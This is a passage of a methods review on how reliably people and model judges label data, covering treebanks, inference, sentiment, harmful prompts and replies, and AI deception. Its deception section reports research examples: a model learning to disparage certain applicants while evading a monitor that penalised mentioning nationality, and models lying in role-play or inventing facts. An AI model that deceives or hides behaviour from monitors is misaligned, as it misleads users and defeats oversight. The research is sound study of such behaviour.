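4. Average the squared distances between trees from the whole collection, which mostly belong to different sentences. This is the expected disagreement, Dₑ.

Alpha is then 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, as for simpler labels.

Skjærholt tested the measure on 100 Norwegian sentences by replacing heads and labels at random. When all of them were replaced, alpha was −0.07, close to the 0 expected by chance. Two variants that adjust for sentence length did worse. One still gave 0.15 when everything was replaced, and the other fell to 0.16 when each head and label had only a 10% chance of being changed.

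On real treebanks, alpha and the attachment score sometimes rank the consistency of annotations differently. Of three sets of Norwegian sentences, the one with the highest attachment score (95.3%) had the lowest alpha (0.979). This can happen because alpha penalises differences in structure more heavily than differences in labels. The gap was widest for the Prague Czech-English Dependency Treebank, with an alpha of 0.959 and an attachment score of 68.0%. Alpha is the better choice for that treebank because its annotators could add and delete nodes, while the attachment score requires both trees to contain the same words. Skjærholt had to leave out 1,178 of the 3,531 sentences to compute the attachment score.

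A high alpha for syntax is still weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Trees for unrelated sentences differ in length as well as structure, which makes Dₑ large. Two people annotating the same sentence will easily disagree less than that, so the usual cut-off of 0.8 means little here. The Norwegian annotators also started from a parser's output, and some of their agreement may come from leaving the same parse unchanged. Babarczy and colleagues found that such help had little effect on accuracy, but their annotators were experts. None of Skjærholt's treebanks is the one used for edge probing, so the figures are only a guide to how well annotators agree on the edge-probing labels.

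### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five labels each for about 57,000 pairs in their dataset, SNLI, which they describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. All five labels matched on 58% of the pairs.

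Adding annotators doesn't necessarily resolve the remaining disagreement. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings formed more than one cluster. If the clusters reflect real differences of opinion, the average rating falls between them and may match almost nobody's view.

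*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. It includes about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, for which only three of the original five labels had matched. The new majority differed from the old one on roughly a quarter of the SNLI pairs and three in ten of the MNLI pairs. These rates show how unstable a three-out-of-five majority is, but they aren't error rates for the full datasets, because the pairs were chosen for their close votes.

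A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for a second annotator when looking for disputed items. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared human disagreement on ChaosNLI with 11 measures of how difficult an item was for models, including low confidence and slow learning. The best rank correlation was 0.44 on the SNLI items and 0.25 on the MNLI items, where 1 would mean that the measure and human disagreement put the items in the same order. For one group of smaller models on MNLI, the measures that ignored the reference label had correlations close to zero.

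### Sentiment and the neutral middle

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a common source of sentiment labels. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, divided 11,855 sentences from film reviews into about 215,000 phrases. Three crowd workers rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. The researchers averaged the ratings and published no kappa or alpha, but they released the individual ratings, so anyone can compute the version of alpha for numerical data.

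Averaging ratings hides the difference between a mild sentence and a divisive one. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as ratings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The five-class version of the dataset uses the neutral label for averages between 0.4 and 0.6, so both sentences get that label. The two-class version, which many probing studies use, leaves out all 2,242 neutral sentences (19% of the total), both mild and divisive. It counts a sentence that averages 0.61 as positive, just like one that averages 0.95.

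Dropping the neutral category makes agreement look better even though the annotators' judgements stay the same. Suppose two annotators label 100 reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They agree on 76 reviews, labelling 35 positive, 35 negative and 6 neutral. Of the other 24, they split between positive and neutral on 10, between negative and neutral on 10, and between positive and negative on 4. Within each of these groups, each annotator chooses each of the two labels half the time.

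| Treatment of neutral | Reviews left | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep three labels | 100 | 76% | 0.61 |
| Merge neutral with negative | 100 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Drop reviews that either annotator called neutral | 74 | 95% | 0.89 |

The kappa of 0.89 is correct for the 74 remaining reviews, but these are the clearest cases, and the score doesn't measure whether a direction fitted to them would order the other 26 sensibly. Merging puts reviews that express no dislike into the "negative" group, so the direction may partly measure enthusiasm instead of the contrast between praise and complaint.

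Annotators disagree about fine-grained emotions more than the published figures first suggest. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) labelled 58,009 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or neutral. Three raters labelled each comment and could choose several labels, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but this is a weak test of agreement, particularly because the extra raters created more chances for a match. At least three raters shared a label on only 31%. A researcher looking for a direction that represents "annoyance" or "disapproval" should check the agreement on that specific emotion, because the overall figures don't measure it.

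### Safety labels on prompts

Some hate speech and abuse datasets keep every annotator's label. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of items with full agreement in three of them: 69% for hate speech in tweets about Brexit (six annotators), 42% for offensive language in tweets about contentious topics of 2020 (five annotators), and 86% for abuse in conversations with chatbots (three to eight annotators). The differences may be partly due to the number of annotators. If each annotator independently gives an item's usual label 95% of the time, three annotators will all agree on 86% of items, but six will all agree on only 74%.

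WildGuardMix is a large collection of prompts with harm labels, which researchers use to train safety classifiers. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled some of its hardest prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, applied them to the rest, and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix marks about 70% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning they disguise a request, for instance as fiction. Six university students first labelled 30 shared prompts to settle the guidelines. The students then rated prompts as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful, without seeing the original labels.

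Ferrao and colleagues merged the ratings into safe and harmful labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on the 225 prompts with more than one annotator. Annotators usually chose neighbouring points on the original scale, so the paper describes most disagreements as local. But the two uncertain ratings are also neighbours, and a disagreement between them changes the binary label. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means annotators gave opposite labels in a little over a fifth of comparisons.

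The new labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts. Annotators changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These prompts were unusually hard for classifiers trained on WildGuardMix, so the 27.5% figure does not show how much of the whole dataset is mislabelled. The students also disagreed with the old labels only slightly more often than they apparently disagreed with each other, so on any one prompt the new label may not be the better one. A small gain in classifier performance is some evidence that the new labels are better overall. A classifier trained with them reached an average F1 of 0.811 on two other datasets, compared with 0.800 using the old labels for the same prompts.

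Judging by the results on natural language inference, the prompts that confuse a classifier are not necessarily the ones that divide people. This also limits the sample, which probably includes some prompts that people find easy and misses others that they would dispute.

### When the label belongs to the reply

A harmful prompt can receive a harmless reply. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They kept each prompt's original label and added an interaction label, which records whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. Two annotators labelled 1,050 of the prompt-reply pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between the two annotators, but only 0.24 between the first annotator's interaction labels and the prompt labels, and 0.17 for the second annotator.

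Mishra and colleagues used a model judge to label the interactions in the full set of 41,944 pairs, and kappa between these labels and the prompt labels was 0.06. This low value doesn't mean that either set of labels is unreliable, because about 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious while the judge found only 3.7% of the replies harmful. Even if every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt, the labels would have matched on only about 51% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.07. The observed value is almost as high as these proportions allow. It is low partly because the models usually didn't comply and partly because "malicious" had several meanings. In one source it meant a harmful instruction, and in two others an attempt to override the model's instructions.

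The two people, by contrast, mostly recognised the same cases but disagreed about how harmful a reply had to be to count. One marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103, and the published agreement rate implies that both marked 93 of the same replies. The kappa of 0.66 was also measured on a sample with a much higher share of harmful replies than the full set the judge went on to label. The judge called 163 of the sample's 1,050 replies harmful, whereas a simple random sample would have had about 38.

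*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark covering 13 language settings. Its labels record whether a text breaks a stated rule taken from local AI regulation. Five models supplied the labels, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four agreed. Ten people then judged each item in a sample of 1,040. Individual answers matched the models' label 88.1% of the time for simple prompts, 82.8% for more elaborate prompts and 72.6% for replies. The researchers had written the replies to fall close to the boundary of a rule, which may explain the lower figure, so these results do not establish that replies are generally harder to judge than prompts.

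These figures measure how well people matched a reference label, so if everyone rejected the label, the score would fall even though they all agreed with each other. Taking the majority of the ten answers raised the match on replies to 82.7%, which suggests that much of the disagreement with the label came from a minority of people on each reply. On the remaining 17.3%, people were evenly split or mostly disagreed with the models. The models had agreed on all these items, so agreement among models doesn't guarantee that people will accept the label.

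Researchers training a probe should choose between labels for the prompt and labels for the reply based on where they read the activations. At the last token of a prompt, the model hasn't yet written a reply for an annotator to judge. A probe trained there on interaction labels has to predict what the model will do, and could succeed by detecting an upcoming refusal.

### Agreement between model judges

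Model judges also disagree, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the items. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five models harmful questions, with and without documents that might help answer them, and had three safety classifiers judge the replies. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

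Overall, LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the replies, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but the gaps were much larger on some subjects. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0%, about twice as many as LlamaGuard. On fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud fits none of them well. Indira Saravanan and Fraser called a reply unsafe if at least two of the three judges flagged it, so in effect a fraud reply counted as unsafe only if both LlamaGuard and WildGuard flagged it.

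A model judge's agreement with people also depends on the question. In the same study, kappa between people and a Claude model was 0.90 to 0.92 on whether a reply matched a reference answer, while kappa between people and a model judge was 0.71 to 0.73 on whether and why a model had refused. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had GPT-4o sort replies in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Its kappa with human labels was about 0.64 on a sample of 3,000, and the study reports a kappa of 0.67 between human annotators. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the judge's kappa was 0.83 with one person and 0.67 with the other. Reporting only the 0.83 would have suggested that the judge agreed with people more than the two people agreed with each other.

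### What moves the rates

The table collects the main figures. Values are comparable only within a statistic, and then only with an eye on the last column.

| Label | Dataset | Annotators | Statistic | Value | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 333 tags | Babarczy and colleagues | 2 experts | Raw agreement | 97.4% | Random extracts of informal writing |
| Part of speech, 18 tags | Same | Same | Raw agreement | 98.5% | Same |
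| Dependencies | Norwegian Dependency Treebank | 2 | Alpha for trees | 0.979–0.989 | Sentences parsed in advance by a program |
| Dependencies | Copenhagen Dependency Treebanks | 2–4 | Alpha for trees | 0.845–0.957 | Danish texts and their translations |
| Semantic roles | Proposition Bank | 2 | Kappa | 0.91–0.93 | Newspaper text |
| Coreference | OntoNotes | 2 | MUC score | 78–89 | English text, by genre |
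| Relations | SemEval Task 8 | 2 | Raw agreement | 58–96% | Web sentences, by relation |
| Inference | SNLI | 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.70 | About a tenth of the dataset |
| Emotion | GoEmotions | 3 or 5 | Three or more raters share a label | 31% | Reddit comments |
| Hate speech | HS-Brexit | 6 | Full agreement | 69% | Tweets found by keyword |
| Offensive language | MD-Agreement | 5 | Full agreement | 42% | Tweets on contentious topics |
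| Abuse | ConvAbuse | 3–8 | Full agreement | 86% | Conversations with chatbots |
| Harmful prompt | WildGuardMix, relabelled | 6 students, at least 2 per item | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | Prompts that classifiers found uncertain |
| Harmful reply | Mishra and colleagues | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 150 replies from each of 7 models, rich in harm |
| Rule-breaking prompt | BabelSafe | 10 | Match with models' label | 83–88% | Items on which 4 of 5 models agreed |
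| Rule-breaking reply | BabelSafe | 10 | Match with models' label | 73% | Same, written to be borderline |
| Safety of reply, 4 labels | IndicSafe | People and GPT-4o | Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | Balanced sample of replies |
| Unsafe reply | RAG-Safety-Bench | 3 model judges | Cohen's kappa | 0.47–0.66 | Replies to harmful questions |

Item selection probably explains many of the differences in agreement. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of ordinary prompts and 75% of borderline ones. Raw agreement will be 93% on a sample that is one-tenth borderline and 75% on one that is entirely borderline, even with the same annotators and instructions. The kappa of 0.55 for WildGuardMix is therefore a reasonable estimate for a study of difficult prompts, but probably too low for one that compares bomb-making instructions with recipes. A researcher who borrows a rate from the table should first check that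 its items were about as difficult as those in the new study.

Agreement seems to depend less on the number of categories than on whether one category lies between others. Cutting the number of part-of-speech tags from 333 to 18 raised agreement by only about one percentage point. In the invented reviews above, a single middle category accounted for 20 of the 24 disagreements, and neutral was also the least reliable label in SNLI. On IndicSafe, giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised kappa between GPT-4o and people only from 0.64 to 0.67. Much of the disagreement there must therefore have been something other than near misses.

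The effect of training is harder to isolate, because projects with expert annotators tend to differ in other ways. The highest alpha in Skjærholt's comparison, 0.991, came from professional linguists who knew the grammar well, but they were choosing among parses the grammar had already produced, which rules out many ways to disagree. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix had taken courses in language processing and practised on shared prompts, but their kappa was only 0.55. None of these comparisons had trained and untrained people label the same items under the same instructions, which would be necessary to separate the effect of training from that of difficulty.

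## Finding out why annotators disagree

An agreement score doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A kappa of 0.55 could come from careless work or from annotators who hold different views. The cause determines whether relabelling would help and what a researcher can say about a probe fitted to the labels.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all be right. Variation can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people hold different opinions, or a question has more than one right answer. Errors, such as slips of attention, are a separate category, and Plank describes telling them apart from variation as an open problem.

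For judging an interpretability claim, it helps to distinguish five causes.

| Cause | Example | What it implies for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | An annotator clicks "safe" by accident on a request for bomb-making instructions | Some of the probe's apparent mistakes are the annotator's, and correcting the labels may be enough |
| Ambiguous item | "How do I shoot my friend at the wedding?" may be about photography | Neither label is a fair test, and a middling score may be the right one |
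| Unclear instructions | A novelist asks how a poison works, and the instructions don't mention fiction | The probe may have learned a blend of two rules |
| Stable differences between people | One annotator objects to all jokes about religion and another to none | The probe reflects the views of particular people, so the claim should say whose |
| Unsettled concept | Researchers don't agree whether a model playing a liar is deceiving anyone | The claim has to be about something narrower than the concept |

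These causes overlap. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that clarifying a vague safety rule often means choosing whose values it should follow, so unclear wording can hide a difference in values.

### Asking the same person again

A simple check is to give annotators the same items again after a delay, without showing them their earlier labels. If they often change their labels, fixed opinions can't fully explain the disagreement. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this check, although many of the others didn't need it.

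They then ran the check on four tasks, using 50 items per task on which the original annotators had disagreed. Sixteen crowd workers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
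| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time on these items, which were chosen for being disputed. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary items.

Comparing the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. If half the annotators always call a comment offensive and half never do, two people picked at random will agree about half the time, but everyone will agree with their own earlier label. If everyone instead picks between the two labels at random with equal probability, both rates of agreement will be 50%. When each person has a fixed probability of choosing each label and decides afresh each time, disagreement between people equals people's disagreement with themselves plus the part due to lasting differences between them.

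In this experiment, people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. Lasting differences between people would therefore account for the remaining 7.5 points, or a little under a quarter of the disagreement. The share is about a third for inference and a fifth for offensive language, which is surprising because people usually consider offensiveness more subjective. If some annotators remembered their earlier labels, the true shares are lower.

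Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the same two measures to classify individual items. If people disagreed with each other but repeated their own labels, the item would be subjective. If they also contradicted themselves, the item would be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation would be poor. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories weren't significantly related to the agreement figures. But this was a weak test, because they often disagreed about the categories, with a kappa of 0.47 for inference and only 0.02 for the task about referring expressions. Relabelling can show that a label is unstable, but not whether the cause is the text or the annotator's attention.

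The delay before annotators label the same item again also matters. Most of the 56 papers that gave enough detail repeated items within a single session, when annotators may remember their earlier answers. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

When someone reverses a label, it is unclear which of the two labels was the mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, addressed this by having annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The procedure has three steps:

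1. Four annotators label 500 inference items from ChaosNLI, all with split votes in the original data. They can give an item more than one label, and they write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 explained labels.
2. At least a month later, the same annotators see every explanation for each item, including their own, without names. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label.
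3. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still endorses their own explanation. If even one of them does, the label stands.

In one item, the text said that preprints for newspapers might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Four annotators judged whether this entailed, contradicted or was neutral toward the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone later accepted their explanations. One chose entailment, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that explanation. The procedure counts contradiction as an error here, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for it.

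Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). Removing the rest raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. The second increase is weak evidence of better labels, because discarding labels that other annotators reject tends to raise agreement anyway.

The annotators had assigned 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these (15%) met the definition of an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. That figure must include items on which one annotator withdrew a label but another stood by it, because 129 errors can affect at most 129 items. After the errors were removed, items still had 1.5 labels on average, and much of the variation therefore remained.

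The main weakness of the design is that annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own. Those who rejected their own explanations may have noticed a slip, been persuaded by a better argument, or deferred to the majority. A researcher could separate these reasons by asking annotators to judge their own explanations before seeing the others. The design is also slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items. Software is not yet a good replacement, since GPT-4, the best automatic method at finding the errors, did worse than people.

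### A statistical model of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as an imperfect measurement and try to estimate where the error comes from. If every item has one true label, their model is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, and the other terms are:

- μⱼ, the item's true label
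- βⱼ, the difficulty or ambiguity of the item, which affects everyone
- ρᵢ, the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as strictness or lack of expertise
- σᵢⱼₜ, passing influences such as tiredness or distraction.

Categories can't be added up, so for categorical labels the sum represents an annotator's underlying tendency to choose the correct label, which a standard curve converts into a probability. When people may legitimately differ, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between annotator i's own settled reading of item j and the shared one.

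Unclear instructions have no separate term. If they confuse everyone on the same items, they add to β. If each annotator settles on a different interpretation, the instructions add to ρ or δ, and their effect looks the same as a difference in values.

Chew and colleagues applied these ideas to the VariErr data. They modelled the chance that a judge in the second round would accept a given annotator's explained label:

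logit P(accept) = α + annotatorᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and α sets the average acceptance rate. The pair term allows for two people accepting each other's reasoning more or less often than you would expect from their general habits. The last column below gives each source's share of the variance the model attributes to these four terms.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
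|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 49% |
| Item | 0.97 | 40% |
| Annotator–judge pair | 0.48 | 10% |
| Annotator | 0.13 | 1% |

A typical judge has about a 90% chance of accepting a typical label, while a judge one standard deviation stricter has about a 76% chance.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one, but their criterion supports this only in part. They expected the variances for annotators and pairs to be much larger than the variance for items if people held different truths, but both are much smaller. The judge is the largest source of variance, which could mean that some judges accept weaker explanations than others, not necessarily that they read the sentences differently.

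They also modelled labelling errors under two definitions, and whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended heavily on the definition. Errors defined as departures from the consensus label varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30), but errors defined as annotators later rejecting their own explanations varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05).

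Two of the other results are weaker than they look. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this effect is partly built into the definition of ambiguity. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one label valid, so at least one person must have chosen a label other than the consensus. The evidence for σ is also weak, because nobody labelled the items twice. The two "occasions" in the model are two ways of scoring the same label.

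Four annotators are also too few to show how much people in general differ. Chew and colleagues describe their method as "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. Two annotators might consistently accept each other's reasoning because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common.

Interpretability researchers can still use the approach, because a simpler version needs only several annotators per item and an identifier for each annotator. If most of the variation is between items, the researcher can inspect the difficult ones and clarify the instructions or set those items aside. If most of it is between people, more items won't help, and the researcher should either train the annotators to apply one standard or fit a separate probe for each group of like-minded annotators.

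### Inferring each annotator's rule

Collecting explanations takes time, and people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues try to infer an annotator's rule from the labels alone, using an "annotator policy model". They first use language models to build a checklist of safety-related concepts, such as ammunition (483 concepts in their main tests), and to record which ones appear in each text. They then fit a simple classifier to each annotator's labels. The classifier treats a text as safe unless it contains concepts, or combinations of concepts, that the annotator tends to label unsafe. Since the rules all use the same checklist, researchers can compare them directly.

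The first test of the method used five model judges and BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts, even when both came from the same model family. BeaverTails doesn't come with detailed guidelines, so unclear instructions may explain some of the disagreement.

The inferred rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of each judge's labels on held-out BeaverTails texts, and 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% therefore holds for only some of the judges. On WildGuardMix, one version of the rules identified only 48% to 62% of the texts that a judge had called unsafe, so the rules leave out a large part of what led the judges to call a text unsafe. In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed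 this difference.

The method's most useful results come from people. DICES is a set of 350 conversations between users and a chatbot, each rated by the same number of people (123). The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's inferred rule with one fitted to labels from safety experts, and found three ways in which raters departed from the experts:

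- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was safe.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The researchers classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the safety policy. They also found differences between demographic groups. For example, when a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject, Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues caution that such findings don't show that age caused the difference and shouldn't be used to predict what an individual will think.

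A probe trained on the first group's labels might work by detecting harmful users, and could match those labels well while measuring little about the chatbot's replies. A researcher can't tell from an inferred rule why a rater followed it. A rater who misread the instructions would produce the same labels as one who believes that a harmful user makes the whole conversation unsafe. To tell them apart, the researcher has to remind both raters of the task and ask them to label the conversations again.

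### Clearer instructions and model judges

Changing the instructions is the most direct way to test whether they are causing disagreement. The researcher rewrites the unclear passage, then randomly assigns new annotators to the old or new version. If agreement is higher with the new version, the old wording caused at least some of the disagreement.

Higher agreement doesn't make the new definition better, since reliable labels can still be invalid. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives the example of counting keywords, which is easy to replicate but usually doesn't measure the intended concept.

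Three doctoral students, 13 language models and a group of crowd workers classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written instructions for each task. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying one set of vague instructions raised agreement among the students and between the students and the models.

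This suggests an easy way to find ambiguous items by running several models and sending the texts on which they disagree to human annotators. It may work better than using a single model's confidence, which was only weakly related to human disagreement on ChaosNLI. But agreement between models doesn't show that an item is clear, as the disputed replies in BabelSafe illustrate.

Asking a model to predict how much people will disagree is a different task, and models that reason better aren't necessarily better at it. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni et al., 2025) found that training models to reason by rewarding correct answers made these predictions worse. One possible reason is that this training encourages a model to settle on a single answer, while the task requires estimating how many people would choose each one.

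### Deception as an unsettled concept

Annotators can be careful, consistent and well instructed even when there is no accepted answer to what they are labelling, as with deception by AI systems. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector for it needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples don't yet exist, for three reasons.

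It is hard to tell whether a model is misleading people strategically or without intent, as a stick insect misleads predators. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The summaries would look the same whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had simply acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

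Role-play is also hard to classify. One test prompt tells a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that an incident has occurred that it could easily cover up. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and described its rigid posture and steady voice as if writing a story. A standard scoring rule would mark this reply as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. When asked directly, larger and newer models tended to answer that most prompts in this test set were implausible as real instructions.

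Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. If the prompt had changed its belief, the claim was false but honest. A researcher who labels the claim a lie is assuming that the model still believed what it says about itself in other conversations.

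Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think that all five have some value but that none is sufficient.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes and whether role-play counts |
| Use the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive usually settles the label | Any deception the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
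| Train a chosen belief into a model | Researchers know what they tried to teach it | They still have to check that the model believes it |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions provide evidence beyond words | There are more possible explanations for the behaviour |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases transfer | They may well do so | Testing this requires the missing examples |

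Annotators can still agree closely about deception. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 600 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, each consisting of a "thought" and a response. The experts followed a written protocol that covered three kinds of deception: making things up, concealing important facts, and being deliberately vague. Their kappa was 0.87 for the thoughts and 0.84 for the responses.

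This is good evidence that two trained people can apply the protocol consistently. It doesn't resolve the problems Smith and colleagues raise, because the experts could agree without addressing them. In one scenario, the model is told that it is preparing a speaker profile, has won no national academic award, and wants to add one to impress the audience. If the model invents an award, both experts can label that as making something up without deciding whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or is playing the part it was given. The labels could therefore support a claim that a probe detects text misrepresenting facts in the prompt, but not a claim that it detects an intention to deceive.

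Agreement was also much lower where the protocol left more to judgement. For responses about education, kappa fell to 0.55, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from a teacher's simplification. The experts settled their disagreements through discussion, so the final labels don't show which cases were difficult. Both experts work on deception in language models and may share assumptions that the protocol doesn't state. Asking people outside the field to apply the protocol would test whether they do.

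A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges the same long rubric, which required evidence that the model being judged was deliberately misleading someone. On a sample of 600 responses, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. The main judge matched the majority of human annotators with an F1 of 0.92 for deceptive responses, but this excludes the items that people had marked as unclear. Asad and colleagues say that agreement between judges is not accuracy, since there are no true deception labels to check the judges against.

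Researchers can test whether the concept itself is the problem by having separate teams label the same responses under different reasonable rubrics. Suppose kappa is 0.85 within each team but only 0.40 between the teams' final labels. Each team labels consistently, so most of the disagreement must come from the definitions. Retraining the annotators would not remove it, and a probe fitted to one team's labels should be named after that team's definition.

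## Calculating what label disagreement does to a probe's score

Suppose a harmfulness probe matches 85% of the reference labels. The remaining 15% includes mistakes by both the probe and the annotators. Under a few assumptions, a researcher can use kappa to estimate how much each contributes.

### A model with independent errors

Assume that every item has a true label, and that half the items are harmful and half are safe. Assume also that annotators make errors independently of one another, each with the same probability e on every item.

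Two annotators agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong, with probability e². Their raw agreement is therefore 1 − 2e(1 − e). Each uses the two labels equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

κ = (1 − 2e(1 − e) − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √κ) / 2.

Let A be the probe's true accuracy. The probe matches a label when it and the annotator are both right or both wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

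observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

A perfect probe has A = 1 and scores 1 − e, which is the score ceiling. With a kappa of 0.60, √κ is about 0.775 and e is about 0.113, so the ceiling is 88.7%.

A majority vote of three annotators is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.035, so the ceiling rises to 96.5%. The formula for observed accuracy still applies, with 0.035 in place of e.

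Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of true accuracy, A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). A probe that scores 85% would have a true accuracy of about 95% if it was scored against single labels, but only about 88% if it was scored against majority labels. Researchers need to know how many annotators each label is based on before they correct a score.

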